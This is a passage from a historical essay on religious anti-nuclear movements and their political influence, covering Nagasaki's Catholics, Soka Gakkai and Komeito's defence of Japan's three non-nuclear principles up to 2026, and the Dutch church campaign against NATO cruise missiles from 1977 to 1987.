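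Nagai Takashi, a radiologist and Catholic convert, lost his wife in the explosion and was already dying of leukaemia. In November 1945 he spoke at a requiem Mass beside the ruins and argued that God had chosen Urakami, citing the change of target and the drift from the aiming point that had brought the bomb there. He said the cathedral had burst into flames on the night of the bombing as the emperor decided to surrender, and that peace had come on 15 August, the feast of the Assumption of Mary. He concluded that the dead were a pure lamb, sacrificed to atone for the sins of all nations in the war, and asked the mourners to give thanks. His book *The Bells of Nagasaki* became a best-seller in 1949, after the American occupation authorities made the publisher add an account of Japanese atrocities in Manila.

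The poet Yamada Kan attacked this reading in 1972. The philosopher Takahashi Shinji later developed the objection, arguing that if God required the deaths, no human being has to answer for them, and that Nagai had therefore excused both the Japanese leaders who prolonged the war and the Americans who dropped the bomb. Nagai's defenders reply that he was comforting people whose neighbours called the bomb a punishment for worshipping a foreign god. Nagai also urged his children, in print, to oppose rearmament even if they had to stand alone.

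It is hard to say whether his theology discouraged protest. Survivors founded their national confederation, Nihon Hidankyo, in Nagasaki in 1956, although Japanese people often contrast an angry Hiroshima with a praying Nagasaki. His theology is more likely to have discouraged protest among Urakami's Catholics, few of whom spoke publicly about the bomb for decades, but they also had other reasons for silence. Many survivors hid their injuries to protect their children's chances of marriage, and the Church distrusted a peace movement in which Communists were prominent.

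Pope John Paul II contradicted the idea that God had sent the bomb when he opened his speech in Hiroshima on 25 February 1981 with the words "War is the work of man." Kataoka Tsuyo, a badly burned survivor from Urakami, had accepted her injuries as God's providence. She said the Pope's words changed her mind, and she spent the following years telling her story in public. In 1982 the Japanese bishops established an annual Ten Days for Peace in August, and Nagasaki's archdiocese much later joined American dioceses in a partnership for nuclear abolition. In 1988 Nagasaki's Catholic mayor, Motoshima Hitoshi, raised the other half of Takahashi's objection when he said that the emperor shared responsibility for the war, and a right-wing extremist later shot and wounded him for saying so.

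Kataoka's account is good evidence that the visit changed some believers, because she described her own views before and after it. There is no sign that it changed Japanese policy. Catholics are well under one percent of the population, too few to threaten a government at an election.

### Petitions, marches and a conference of religions

The mass movement began in Tokyo. After fallout from the American Bravo test reached the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* in March 1954, housewives in the Suginami district helped start a petition against hydrogen bombs. By August 1955 more than 30 million people had signed, about a third of the population. The organisers blamed no particular country, so conservatives, Socialists, trade unions and temple congregations could all take part. Much of the Japanese anger that worried Dulles in 1958 came from this petition. The petition owed more to neighbourhood groups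 and fear of contaminated fish than to any religious body.

A permanent council, Gensuikyo, grew out of the petition and soon divided along party lines. Conservatives and moderate socialists left in 1961, complaining of Communist control. In 1963 the Socialists and Communists split over whether to oppose nuclear tests by all countries, including Communist ones, and over the test ban treaty, which the Japanese Communists rejected. The Socialists and their unions set up a rival council, Gensuikin, in 1965. The two councils held joint conferences from 1977 to 1985 and then separated again.

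Nipponzan Myohoji, a small Buddhist order, protested through long walks, which people could join without agreeing on a resolution. Its founder, Fujii Nichidatsu, had met Gandhi in the 1930s and preached strict nonviolence. The monks beat hand drums and chant the title of the Lotus Sutra as they walk. In 1958 one of them, Nishimoto Atsushi, set out to walk the thousand kilometres from Hiroshima to Tokyo. Others joined him on the way, and Gensuikyo made the march an annual event. Members of the order later walked across the United States and built "peace pagodas" in several Western countries.

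Its most concrete success was against an air base. In 1955 and 1956 its monks sat with farmers at Sunagawa, near Tokyo, to stop surveyors from measuring land for a longer American runway, and the police beat them. The government suspended the survey, and the Americans eventually gave up the extension. Most of the protesters were farmers, students and union members, and the farmers' refusal to sell was probably decisive, though pictures of police clubbing monks at prayer also hurt the government.

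Another Buddhist, Niwano Nikkyo, who led the large lay movement Rissho Kosei-kai, preferred to work through conferences. He helped to organise the first World Conference on Religion and Peace, held in Kyoto in October 1970, where delegates from some ten religions and about 39 countries discussed disarmament, development and human rights. Its secretary-general, the American Unitarian minister Homer Jack, had earlier directed SANE, the committee that campaigned against nuclear testing. The conference became a permanent organisation, now Religions for Peace, and gave religious leaders a way to address the UN together. No government is known to have changed a nuclear policy because of it.

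### Soka Gakkai

Soka Gakkai, the largest lay Buddhist movement, stayed out of the Kyoto conference. It followed the thirteenth-century monk Nichiren and regarded other sects as false. The wartime government had imprisoned its first two leaders for refusing to honour Shinto talismans, and one died in custody. The other, Toda Josei, rebuilt the movement after the war by recruiting aggressively among poor migrants to the cities.

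On 8 September 1957 Toda told some 50,000 young members in a Yokohama stadium that anyone who used nuclear weapons, from whatever country, should be sentenced to death. As a Buddhist, he meant that humanity has an inviolable right to live and that whoever threatens it is a devil; he was not proposing a criminal code. He asked them to spread this idea around the world. Because Toda condemned anyone who used the weapons, his followers never had to decide whether a Soviet bomb was better than an American one, the question that divided Gensuikyo a few years later.

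Toda died in 1958, and his successor, Ikeda Daisaku, turned the declaration into a programme. According to Soka Gakkai's histories, its youth members collected ten million signatures for abolition, which Ikeda gave to the UN secretary-general in January 1975. The *History* timeline of Komeito, the political party that the movement founded, dates a petition with ten million signatures to June 1982, during a UN special session on disarmament. There may have been two petitions. Either way, the figure shows how well the movement could organise its members, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the signers felt, since people often sign to oblige a neighbour.

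Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the worldwide body that Ikeda founded in 1975, made the UN its main audience. It opened an exhibition on nuclear arms at UN headquarters in 1982, which it later took to Moscow and Beijing, and gained consultative status with the UN in 1983. Ikeda published disarmament proposals every January. *Toward a World Without Nuclear Weapons*, a lecture by Kawai, an official of Soka Gakkai's peace committee, traces the movement's next campaign to Ikeda's 2006 proposal on the UN. SGI launched that campaign, the "People's Decade for Nuclear Abolition", in September 2007, fifty years after Toda's speech, and became a partner in the campaign for the ban treaty. Few religious peace efforts have lasted as long, and hardly any others had a party in parliament.

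### Komeito and the resolution of 1971

Ikeda proposed Komeito to a meeting of young men's leaders in May 1964, according to the party's *Birth of Our Party*, and it held its founding convention that November. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, held a majority, and Komeito placed itself between the LDP and the Socialists. By the end of 1969 it had 47 seats in the lower house and was the third-largest party there. In 1970, after a scandal over attempts to suppress a critical book, it formally separated from Soka Gakkai, but the movement's members still supplied most of its votes and campaign workers.

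Prime Minister Sato Eisaku announced the three non-nuclear principles, which did not come from Komeito, to a parliamentary committee on 11 December 1967. In a text reprinted by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan as *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, he spoke of "not possessing, not producing and not permitting the introduction of nuclear weapons". The following month he paired them with a policy of relying on American nuclear deterrence. In 1969 he privately told the American ambassador that the principles were nonsense.

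Komeito got its chance in the dispute over Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945 and where it kept many bases and nuclear weapons. Sato had negotiated the island's return. On 17 November 1971 the LDP cut off debate and forced the agreement through a committee, and the opposition parties refused to continue. The LDP could have ratified the agreement alone, but it did not want to settle such an important matter without the opposition present. Komeito and the small Democratic Socialist Party agreed to return to the chamber, and the LDP accepted a resolution on nuclear weapons and bases. The Socialists and Communists stayed away. On 24 November the lower house approved both the agreement and the resolution.

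The resolution, reproduced in Okinawa Prefecture's *Main Diet Resolutions and Cabinet Decisions on the US Bases*, asks the government to observe the three principles, to make clear that no nuclear weapons will be on Okinawa when it is returned or be brought back later, and to reduce the bases soon. No sponsor appears in the text, and Komeito's timeline omits the resolution. The order of events still supports giving Komeito and the Democratic Socialists joint credit for it. Their only leverage was their attendance, and they traded it for the resolution while the LDP wanted them there. By contrast, the Socialists and Communists gathered 20,000 people in a Tokyo park a week later, The Press' *OKINAWA TREATY* (1971) reported, but by then the agreement was due to take effect whatever the upper house did.

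The movement's centrist position had already given it some influence on Okinawa. Miyagi (2018), in *The Influence of Centrist Forces in the Chief Executive Election*, describes its local affiliate as a "buffer party" between left and right that both the Japanese and American governments tried to manage during the island's 1968 election.

The resolution gave the principles firmer standing. Until then they had been only a statement of government policy, as Japan Press Weekly's *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'* points out. Afterwards, prime ministers described them as lasting national policy, and parliament reaffirmed them in 1976, 1978 and 1982. But a parliamentary resolution is not a law, so a government can legally depart from it.

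### The secret arrangements

Sato had already agreed to depart from it. When he and President Nixon settled Okinawa's return in Washington in November 1969, Nixon agreed to remove the nuclear weapons but wanted to be able to bring them back. A secret Foreign Ministry record, *Background to Paragraph 8 of the Joint Communiqué* (1969), shows that Sato's delegation expected this and feared it might have to put something in writing. The two leaders then signed a secret minute in which Sato promised to meet any such request in an emergency without delay. The Japan Times (2017), reporting on a declassified American document, confirmed that Japan had officially consented. In 1971, the lower house asked Sato to make sure that the weapons would never return. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, partly for the three principles.

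A second arrangement concerned ships. The security treaty of 1960 required the United States to consult Japan before introducing nuclear weapons. In *On the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2022), the former foreign minister Okada Katsuya quotes a secret record from 1960 stating that this duty did not affect existing procedures for American ships entering Japanese ports. The Americans took this to mean that a warship carrying nuclear weapons could call at Yokosuka without "introducing" them. For half a century Japanese governments told the public that port calls did count as introduction, and that since the Americans had never asked to consult, no weapons had come.

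This was tested in 1972, when the US Navy was preparing to base the aircraft carrier *Midway* at Yokosuka. The State Department recommended removing the ship's nuclear weapons, but according to the Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella*, the navy's chief vetoed this as "operationally unacceptable". The ship stayed for nearly two decades. As foreign minister in 2009, Okada appointed a panel of historians to examine the secret agreements. The panel's *Report of the Expert Committee on the So-called "Secret Agreements"* (Kitaoka, Hatano and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the two governments had tacitly agreed not to press each other about port calls.

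The 1971 resolution therefore had less effect on weapons than its standing suggests. Nixon had agreed two years earlier to remove nuclear weapons from Okinawa. They continued to pass through Japanese ports until 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew them from American surface ships and attack submarines for reasons unrelated to Japan. The resolution did make it politically harder to change the policy openly, so governments that wanted an exception had to keep it secret.

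### In government, outside the ban treaty

In July 1972, while Komeito was still in opposition, its leader, Takeiri Yoshikatsu, carried China's terms for diplomatic relations to the new prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei. From then on, according to The Tokyo Foundation, the party had a special relationship with Tanaka's faction and an insider's role in government. In October 1999 it joined a coalition with the LDP. The coalition lasted until 2025, apart from three years when both parties were in opposition.

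The LDP needed Komeito because Soka Gakkai's members vote reliably and support the candidates the party tells them to, including those from the LDP. *Komeito's Soka Gakkai Protesters and Supporters* notes that Komeito's 35 lower-house seats gave the coalition its two-thirds majority after the 2014 election. Komeito used its leverage to obtain welfare measures and limits on military policy. It also accepted the dispatch of troops to Iraq and an unpopular law on state secrets. In 2014 and 2015, after negotiating narrower conditions, it agreed that Japan could help defend an ally under attack. Some Soka Gakkai members protested outside parliament with the movement's flags. The University of Navarra's *Komeito's exit and the future of Japanese pacifism* judges that the party could not stop Japan's military normalisation "but it slowed and constrained it".

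Komeito could not get Japan to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Members may not assist or encourage anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and Japan's defence rests on an American threat to use them. To join, Japan would have had to give up that protection or radically reinterpret it while China and North Korea were both adding to their arsenals. The LDP would not consider joining. When members of several parties discussed a new parliamentary resolution on abolition, an LDP lawmaker told the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that even a reference to the treaty would be difficult.

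Komeito itself did not press for Japan to join the treaty. Its leaders praised it and asked the government to attend meetings as an observer, which the government never did. Some of the party's local politicians opposed even observer status. A councillor in Noda City, near Tokyo, did so in one debate, and in December 2024 he spoke for the party against a petition to join the treaty. He pointed out that the nuclear powers had stayed away from it, while both nuclear and non-nuclear states took part in the NPT. His position was not necessarily the national party's, but he was defending the government's argument while SGI was campaigning for the treaty around the world.

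A small coalition partner has to choose which issues it would leave government over, and Komeito never threatened to leave over the treaty. The LDP had no reason to think it might. Komeito also had little reason to worry about losing Soka Gakkai's voters, because most kept supporting it through repeated military compromises. Such loyalty helps a party bargain with a larger partner, but it gives members less influence over their own party. In May 2025, while still in government, Komeito (2025) published a "Peacebuilding Vision" whose main proposal was a regional security organisation for Northeast Asia, which could exist alongside American deterrence.

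### After the coalition

On 10 October 2025 the party's leader, Saito Tetsuo, told Takaichi Sanae, the new head of the LDP, that the coalition was over. China News Service traces the break to the LDP's political funding scandal, which had led both parties to lose seats. Takaichi, a conservative who had long wanted to revise the third principle, became prime minister with support from the Japan Innovation Party, which also wanted to revise it.

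Within five weeks, government sources were telling reporters that Takaichi was considering reviewing that principle, according to Xinhua's *Japan's main opposition party head urges gov't to uphold non-nuclear principles* (2025). Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency and is hostile to Japanese rearmament, but its reports on this subject mostly relay Japanese newspapers and agencies. In December a senior official suggested that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. Saito condemned the remark in Komeito's *Saito blasts senior official's comment on nuclear weapons* (2025).

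By then Komeito could only object. In January 2026 its lower-house members joined those of the Constitutional Democratic Party, the main opposition, in a Centrist Reform Alliance, which lost heavily in a snap election the next month. The alliance split in September, and 28 lower-house members returned to Komeito. The party now has 49 seats in the two houses, an ageing and shrinking base, and a new leader, Okamoto Mitsunari, according to Japan Today's *Japan opposition party Komeito selects new leader after merger talks collapse*. Komeito sits with a small opposition group, the Democratic Reform Party. *Komeito Not to Back LDP Candidates in Unified Local Polls* (2026) reported that the party made that decision about the coming local elections in late November.

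The government has been preparing to revise its three main security documents by the end of 2026. In June the Japan Innovation Party called for a "realistic review" of the third principle. According to Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), the prime minister's office had urged the party to go further than the LDP could. One reason for the review is a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States expects to deploy on submarines after 2032. Those submarines could call at Yokosuka, which would revive the problem that Bush's withdrawal had removed.

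Komeito's Isa Shinichi questioned Takaichi in parliament on 14 October, arguing that neither a prime minister nor a cabinet decision could overturn the three non-nuclear principles, as Akinai (2026) reported in *Komeito's Isa Questions the Review of the Third Principle*. Takaichi answered that the government still upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that by November the government was leaning towards keeping them and adding an exception for emergencies. The exception, similar to one Sato had made in secret, would draw on Okada's 2010 statement that if Japan's security ever depended on a port call by a nuclear-armed ship, the government of the day would have to decide and explain itself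 to the public.

The most direct evidence of what Komeito had prevented concerns Japan's arms export rules. Their preamble promises to observe the three non-nuclear principles, and the government is considering whether to remove that promise. A government source told the *Asahi Shimbun* that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited the current administration, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). Officials rarely credit a former partner with a restraint, as this source did in explaining the possible removal. The government had already allowed exports of lethal weapons in principle in April.

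Even so, Komeito left around the time that a prime minister who already wanted to revise the principles took office, with a new partner that encouraged the change. A more cautious LDP leader might have left the principles alone even without Komeito in government. Judging by its earlier record, Komeito would probably have delayed or diluted a revision if it had stayed, but it had also tolerated a good deal to remain in office.

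Other opponents are now at least as visible. Xinhua's *Record number of Japanese local assemblies urge Takaichi gov't to uphold non-nuclear* (2026) reports that at least 128 local assemblies have asked parliament to keep the principles since Takaichi took office, the most since parliament began accepting such opinions in 2000. The prefectural assemblies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did so unanimously, which means their LDP members agreed. According to Komeito's *Groups submit more signatures to gov't endorsing anti-nuclear treaty* (2026), survivors' groups have gathered 3.67 million signatures urging Japan to join the ban treaty, and a Komeito legislator spoke when they delivered the latest batch in June. In early December 2026 the cabinet had still not made its final decision on the exception.

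## The Netherlands: a church campaign against cruise missiles, 1977–1987

A few Christian Democratic members of the Dutch parliament could have brought down their government over nuclear weapons, whereas Komeito never threatened to leave a Japanese government over the issue. A church organisation spent years trying to win over those Dutch members and their voters.

The organisation behind the campaign was the Interchurch Peace Council, usually known by its Dutch initials, IKV, which Catholic and Protestant churches founded in 1966. For ten years, according to *Hollanditis* (2019), an account by the peace activists Jim and Nancy Forest, it mainly prepared an annual Peace Week, which churches throughout the country held in late September. Some council members thought this achieved little. At a 1974 meeting, they complained that Peace Week was too much about "just organizing an evening" and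 collecting some money, according to the Wilson Center's *The Inter-Church Peace Council and the Nuclear Arms Race*, a study of IKV's archive.

### One demand

The Peace Week of 1976 disappointed its organisers. Its newspaper had given a lot of space to both policymakers and activists who were alarmed about the arms race, but had left readers with no idea what to do about it. In March 1977 IKV's chairman, Ben ter Veer, who studied war and peace at the University of Groningen, proposed a narrower focus. His draft, IKV's *Concept Peace Week and Peace Paper 1977* (1977), made "one single demand", the removal of nuclear weapons from Europe, beginning with the Netherlands.

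The Netherlands had held American nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and its own forces trained to use some of them. Ter Veer argued that if one small NATO country openly removed these weapons, everyone would see that "the hellhounds do not immediately break loose", which might help the stalled East-West talks. His argument relied on a theory of small steps, in which one side makes a limited cut without waiting for a treaty and expects the other to respond with its own. He admitted that removing the weapons was risky, but thought continuing as before was riskier.

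He also wanted IKV to stop debating with the foreign ministry, which he called "shadow-boxing" under rules that the professionals had written, and to win over the population instead. In June the secretary, Mient Jan Faber, told the local groups how in a newsletter, IKV (1977). They should ask parish and church councils to take a position, which could later go up to a synod or the bishops, rather than hold yet another panel discussion on the pros and cons of nuclear weapons. They should also approach the local branches of political parties. Anyone who signed IKV's manifesto committed to raising the matter at home, in the parish and in the party, and to voting primarily on whether a party would remove the weapons. Faber wanted Dutch politicians to be able to tell NATO that "we have no choice: we are only representatives of the people". He hoped the country would be free of nuclear weapons within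 about ten years.

The method suited Dutch politics unusually well. The Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA), a new alliance of one Catholic and two Protestant parties, drew its voters and branch officials from the same congregations as IKV's local groups, which eventually numbered several hundred. Local church discussions could therefore reach members of parliament through their own party. From December 1977 the CDA governed with the conservative-liberal VVD, under the Christian Democrat Dries van Agt. The two parties held 77 of the 150 seats, so three defectors could defeat them.

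IKV was also lucky in its timing. In *The political opportunity structure of the Dutch peace movement*, the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi argues that the Dutch political system usually tries to integrate protesters, and that Labour, the largest party on the left, had opened to new movements just as the wave of protest began.

Faber's memoir dates the campaign to discussions in the winter of 1976–77, but the Wilson Center study found the idea of a unilateral Dutch step in an IKV paper from January 1972. Some officials were also open to IKV's ideas before the campaign started. In 1975 a civil servant told Faber that people in the foreign and defence ministries were interested in the theory of small steps, and the next year a Dutch diplomat in Geneva sent him a sympathetic letter. The government's later hesitation therefore came partly from its own doubts and partly from public pressure.

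### The neutron bomb

In June 1977, three months before the church campaign began, news broke that the United States planned to produce neutron bombs, small warheads that kill mainly by radiation and damage buildings less than other nuclear weapons do. The Dutch Communist Party led the protests. Its campaign "Stop the Neutron Bomb" printed tens of thousands of copies of a single poster, according to IISG's *Stop the neutron bomb*, and collected more than a million signatures on a national petition.

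IKV's council discussed the petition in November. Its members agreed with the text but decided not to endorse it because they worried about the independence of their own new campaign. According to the minutes, Ter Veer expected the weapon to arrive despite the protests. The council also considered a mass demonstration. Some members wanted to time it using information from contacts in the defence ministry, even though the council had just given up on working through the elite.

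Ter Veer was wrong about the neutron bomb. In March 1978 the defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, a Christian Democrat, resigned because the cabinet would not reject the weapon outright. A month later President Carter postponed its production. West Germany's reluctance to accept the bomb and Carter's own doubts probably influenced him more than Dutch signatures did. But the affair gave the Dutch movement confidence, and van Agt had lost a minister from his own party over a nuclear weapon.

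### The reservation of December 1979

In 1979 NATO prepared to station 572 new American missiles in five West European countries while offering to negotiate with Moscow about the new Soviet SS-20 missile. The Dutch share was 48 cruise missiles. The historian Ruud van Dijk uses government papers in the Wilson Center's *Explaining Dutch Reservations About NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision* to show how van Agt's cabinet tried to change the plan.

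In October the new defence minister, Willem Scholten, asked the Americans to settle for half as many missiles. Carter replied that it was too late for major changes, though he promised to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe. Under pressure from Christian Democrats in parliament, the cabinet then asked its allies to separate the decision to produce the missiles from the decision to deploy them, but the allies refused this too.

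Van Agt spent the week before NATO's meeting visiting five allied capitals. He told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that "a mass psychotic movement" was sweeping over his country. If he accepted the missiles unconditionally, so many CDA members would desert him that the coalition would fall, and polls suggested that a left-of-centre government more critical of NATO would replace it. On 12 December the Netherlands endorsed NATO's plan but postponed for two years its decision on the 48 missiles it was meant to host.

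This is good evidence that the opposition influenced policy, because a prime minister was privately explaining his reasons to his allies at the time. Van Agt wanted concessions, which gave him some reason to exaggerate his troubles, but the Americans took them seriously. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried that Dutch opposition would weaken support for the missiles in Belgium and West Germany.

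It is weaker evidence for IKV in particular. Labour and the Communists opposed the missiles too, and van Dijk's longer study, *'A mass psychosis'* (2012), finds great reluctance inside the cabinet as well as in parliament. But IKV could reach Christian Democrats better than either party could, and van Agt was afraid of losing their votes. The Netherlands and Belgium, the two small countries with doubts, also had more leverage than usual that autumn. According to *Limits of Détente or Limits of Democracy?* (2024), dealings among the United States, Britain and West Germany had given the Dutch and Belgians a key role in the decision, and the two countries put the whole agreement at risk before going along with it.

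### Two marches and a formula

IKV organised a demonstration in Amsterdam in November 1981, and about 400,000 people came. A month later the government, by then a coalition of the CDA with Labour and a smaller party, postponed its decision again. Voorhoeve reports in *Pacifist-Neutralism in Western Europe* that the defence minister explained the delay by saying the American-Soviet talks in Geneva had only just started.

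IKV then joined the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, the trade union federation FNV and other groups in a committee against the cruise missiles. On 29 October 1983 the committee brought about 550,000 people to The Hague, roughly one in 26 of the population. It was the largest demonstration in Dutch history. *Voordat de bom valt* (Peer 2022), a thesis on press coverage of the dispute, describes whole families marching with church groups, and children painting bedsheets to carry as banners. It also quotes the sociologist Bart Tromp, who remembered marriages breaking up and people suddenly becoming angry about military questions they had never thought about before.

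By then Ruud Lubbers, another Christian Democrat, was prime minister in a new coalition with the VVD. The Press' *Cruise site* (1983) reported that his government had already chosen an air base at Woensdrecht, near the Belgian border, to house the missiles if it accepted them. The coalition's majority was larger than van Agt's, but still not safe. In the spring of 1984, Time's *The Netherlands* described the CDA's left wing as ready to defect under the influence of European pacifism and IKV's urging. A senior NATO diplomat told the magazine that Lubbers might lose if parliament voted that day.

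On 1 June 1984 the cabinet announced that its decision would depend partly on the Soviet Union, which then had 378 SS-20s in place. If the Soviet Union had more than that in November 1985, the Netherlands would accept all 48 cruise missiles. If the two superpowers reached an agreement before then, the Netherlands would accept fewer. In either case the missiles would arrive by the end of 1988, two years later than NATO wanted.

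Parliament approved this by a narrow majority in the early hours of 14 June. If Lubbers had lost, a Labour-led government opposed to the missiles would probably have come to power, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dutch give go-ahead to Euromissile deployment*. The formula let doubtful Christian Democrats tell their congregations that the Soviet Union could still prevent deployment, and it let the VVD tell its voters that the missiles would probably come. In an essay that summer, Cohen (1984) described Lubbers defending a position between a left that cared only for its conscience and a VVD that cared too little about arms control. A NATO official called the formula the best outcome anyone could have hoped for, and even people in the peace movement found it ingenious.

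It also put the movement in a difficult position. IKV had asked the Netherlands to act without waiting for the Soviet Union, but the formula made the Dutch decision depend on Soviet behaviour, which parish councils could not influence.

### The petition and the decision to deploy

The committee spent much of 1985 collecting signatures. Most accounts put the total at about 3.75 million, a quarter of the population. Peer gives nearly 3 million, while the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan* reported almost 4 million at the time. Lubbers received the petition and spoke at a peace rally in The Hague on 26 October, and six days later his cabinet decided to deploy the missiles.

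NATO had just counted 441 SS-20s, over the limit of 378. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced in October that the number facing Europe was back at its June 1984 level, but the Dutch formula also counted missiles in Asia. Lubbers wrote in a letter to parliament that further delay would "call into question the reliability of the Netherlands as a NATO partner". By then, loyalty to the alliance probably mattered more to the government than it had in 1979. A student thesis from Uppsala University, *Rather a Soviet in my Bed, than Missiles Overhead* (2024), concludes that domestic pressure was strongest at the beginning of the crisis and that the need for NATO solidarity grew as it went on. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium had all begun to deploy their missiles, and the Netherlands was the only planned host country that had not.

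Lubbers still had to make a concession to win the votes. His government announced that once the missiles arrived, it would stop training two squadrons of F-16 fighters and 13 Orion patrol aircraft to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Cut 6 Nuclear War Roles to Just 2* reported that this, together with two other tasks NATO had agreed to phase out, would cut the Dutch forces' nuclear roles from six to two. The other allies were furious. At a meeting that December, Britain's defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, suggested that the Dutch had given in to the protesters. His Dutch counterpart, Jacob de Ruiter, answered that without the cut parliament might have refused the missiles, according to The Press' *Netherlands criticised over nuclear reduction* (1985). De Ruiter was defending himself and may have overstated the danger, but he directly linked a change in nuclear policy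 to doubts within the governing parties.

Parliament approved the deployment treaty with the United States in February 1986 by 79 votes to 70, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). Labour had promised to reverse the decision if it won the election that May, but the CDA gained nine seats and Lubbers stayed in office. Many people who had signed the petition must have voted for him or his coalition partner, or not voted at all, despite what the 1977 manifesto had asked of its signers.

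Builders put up three large shelters at Woensdrecht, according to *Woensdrecht*, a guide to the airfield. The missiles never came, because in December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which abolished them.

### "Hollanditis"

The historian Walter Laqueur made the best-known attack on the movement in 1981, when he coined the name "Hollanditis" for a neutralism he thought was spreading from the Netherlands to its neighbours. Joris Voorhoeve, a political scientist who later led the VVD, listed symptoms including a preference for neutrality, exaggerated hopes of dialogue with the East, little appreciation for Western society and an unwillingness to make clear decisions. He found some truth in Laqueur's account but thought it overstated, since most Dutch people still supported NATO and the country's conventional forces performed very well in exercises. He partly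 blamed the Dutch political elite for not explaining or defending NATO's policy very convincingly.

The evidence is strongest for the last of those symptoms. Governments put off a decision for six years, and a majority of the public wanted the Netherlands to be a reliable ally but also opposed the missiles. It is less clear that the churches had made people neutralist. IKV asked for the removal of nuclear weapons without making departure from NATO a condition, and the government it pressed most successfully wanted to stay in the alliance.

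A more serious charge is that the campaign weakened NATO's bargaining position. If Moscow expected public pressure to keep the missiles out, it had no reason to give up any of its own in exchange. NATO's supreme commander, General Bernard Rogers, said in 1984 that anything short of the full 572 missiles would "convince the Soviets they're right in being intransigent". Lubbers used a similar argument in his letter to parliament the following year. The reasoning is sound, but the Dutch case is a poor test of it because the Netherlands was due to receive only 48 of the missiles, and the Soviet Union faced the others regardless. The Soviet Union eventually agreed to scrap all its SS-20s, so Dutch delay did not prevent a treaty, though it could have slowed one. Whether protest helped bring about the treaty is harder to judge.

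Some of the strongest objections came from within the churches. Marga Klompé, a former cabinet minister and a leading Catholic in the CDA, opposed the confrontational approach from the start. She preferred the older Peace Weeks, in which ministers and activists shared a platform. IKV's relations with its founding churches became more difficult as it became more political. IKV could cite a Reformed synod's 1962 declaration that a Christian could not in conscience take part in a nuclear war. But someone could accept that principle and still want the Dutch government to negotiate before disarming. IKV's opponents set up a rival interchurch committee to argue for disarmament by both sides.

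### What the campaign won

The campaign's clearest result was a two-year delay. NATO had wanted the missiles in place by 1986, but the formula of June 1984 moved the date to 1988, and the INF Treaty was signed before then. Without the postponement, the missiles would probably have stood at Woensdrecht for a few years until the treaty required their removal. The campaign therefore kept 48 missiles out of the country for a limited time, mainly by dividing the party that had to approve them.

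This is more than most protest movements of the period can show. The political scientist Thomas Rochon concluded in *Mobilizing for Peace* (1988) that the West European campaigns changed public debate about nuclear weapons much more than they changed policy. Lawrence Wittner argues throughout his history of the disarmament movement that popular pressure restrained governments. The Dutch record up to 1984 supports Wittner, because the ministers' own papers show the restraint. Rochon's conclusion fits 1985 better, when the largest petition in the country's history failed to stop the cabinet. The opposition was most effective in 1979, when the government's majority was smallest and no other country had yet deployed the missiles. Neither of the large marches had taken place by then, so the size of the protests alone does not explain the difference.

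IKV did not win its original demand. The planned cut in nuclear roles depended on the arrival of the cruise missiles, and Dutch F-16s kept their nuclear task. In 2013 Lubbers, long retired, publicly confirmed that American nuclear bombs were still at Volkel air base and said he had never expected those "silly things" to be there so long.

The campaign did not revive the churches either. The share of Dutch people who belonged to a church fell from 64 to 50 percent between 1966 and 1980 (Duco Hellema, in van Dam and Wielenga, *Religion als Zündstoff*, 2014), and Catholics left in especially large numbers. IKV built its campaign on parishes that were losing members, particularly the young. IKV continued after the missile dispute and later merged with the Dutch branch of Pax Christi to form the organisation now called PAX.

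## West Germany, East Germany and Britain, 1979–1989

In November 1983, while the Dutch government was still putting off its decision, the first American missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany on NATO's schedule. Churches in both countries had argued about them for years, and Christian groups had organised one of the largest protests in West German history. The Soviet Union responded by stationing new missiles in East Germany, where churches could not press their case through free elections or a free parliament. Church protest stopped none of these deployments, but in East Germany it had unintended consequences.

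### The compromise of 1959

West German Protestants had already argued over nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, when Konrad Adenauer's government wanted its new army to be able to fire American nuclear warheads. The dispute almost split their church. According to *The relevance of the Heidelberg Theses today* (2020), a commission of experts from several fields kept the church together with a compromise, the Heidelberg Theses of 1959.

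The commission's leader, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, borrowed an idea from quantum physics. Light behaves like a wave in some experiments and like particles in others, and physicists need both descriptions although they seem contradictory. The theses treated two Christian responses to the bomb in the same way. One Christian may refuse any part in nuclear defence, while another may serve in an army that relies on nuclear weapons to preserve peace and freedom. In this view, each helps the other, because the weapons protect a state in which objectors can live by their convictions, and the objectors keep open the possibility of a different policy. The theses called nuclear deterrence "still" possible for a Christian, which suggested a time limit, but they did not set one.

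In October 1981 the Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), the federation of regional Protestant churches, renewed the compromise in a memorandum on peace. Wiechmann (2011), in *Der Streit um die Bergpredigt*, a history of the Christian peace movement, describes the EKD as rejecting the use of nuclear weapons but reluctantly accepting deterrence as a way to prevent war. The EKD's leaders had reason to be cautious, because its members voted for all the main parties and paid a church tax collected by the state. Condemning deterrence outright would have meant telling millions of them, including soldiers and their chaplains, that they were doing wrong. The EKD deliberately abandoned the compromise in 2007, as Körtner (2024) explains in *Heidelberg revisited?*, but its 2025 memorandum reopened the question.

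### Hamburg and Bonn

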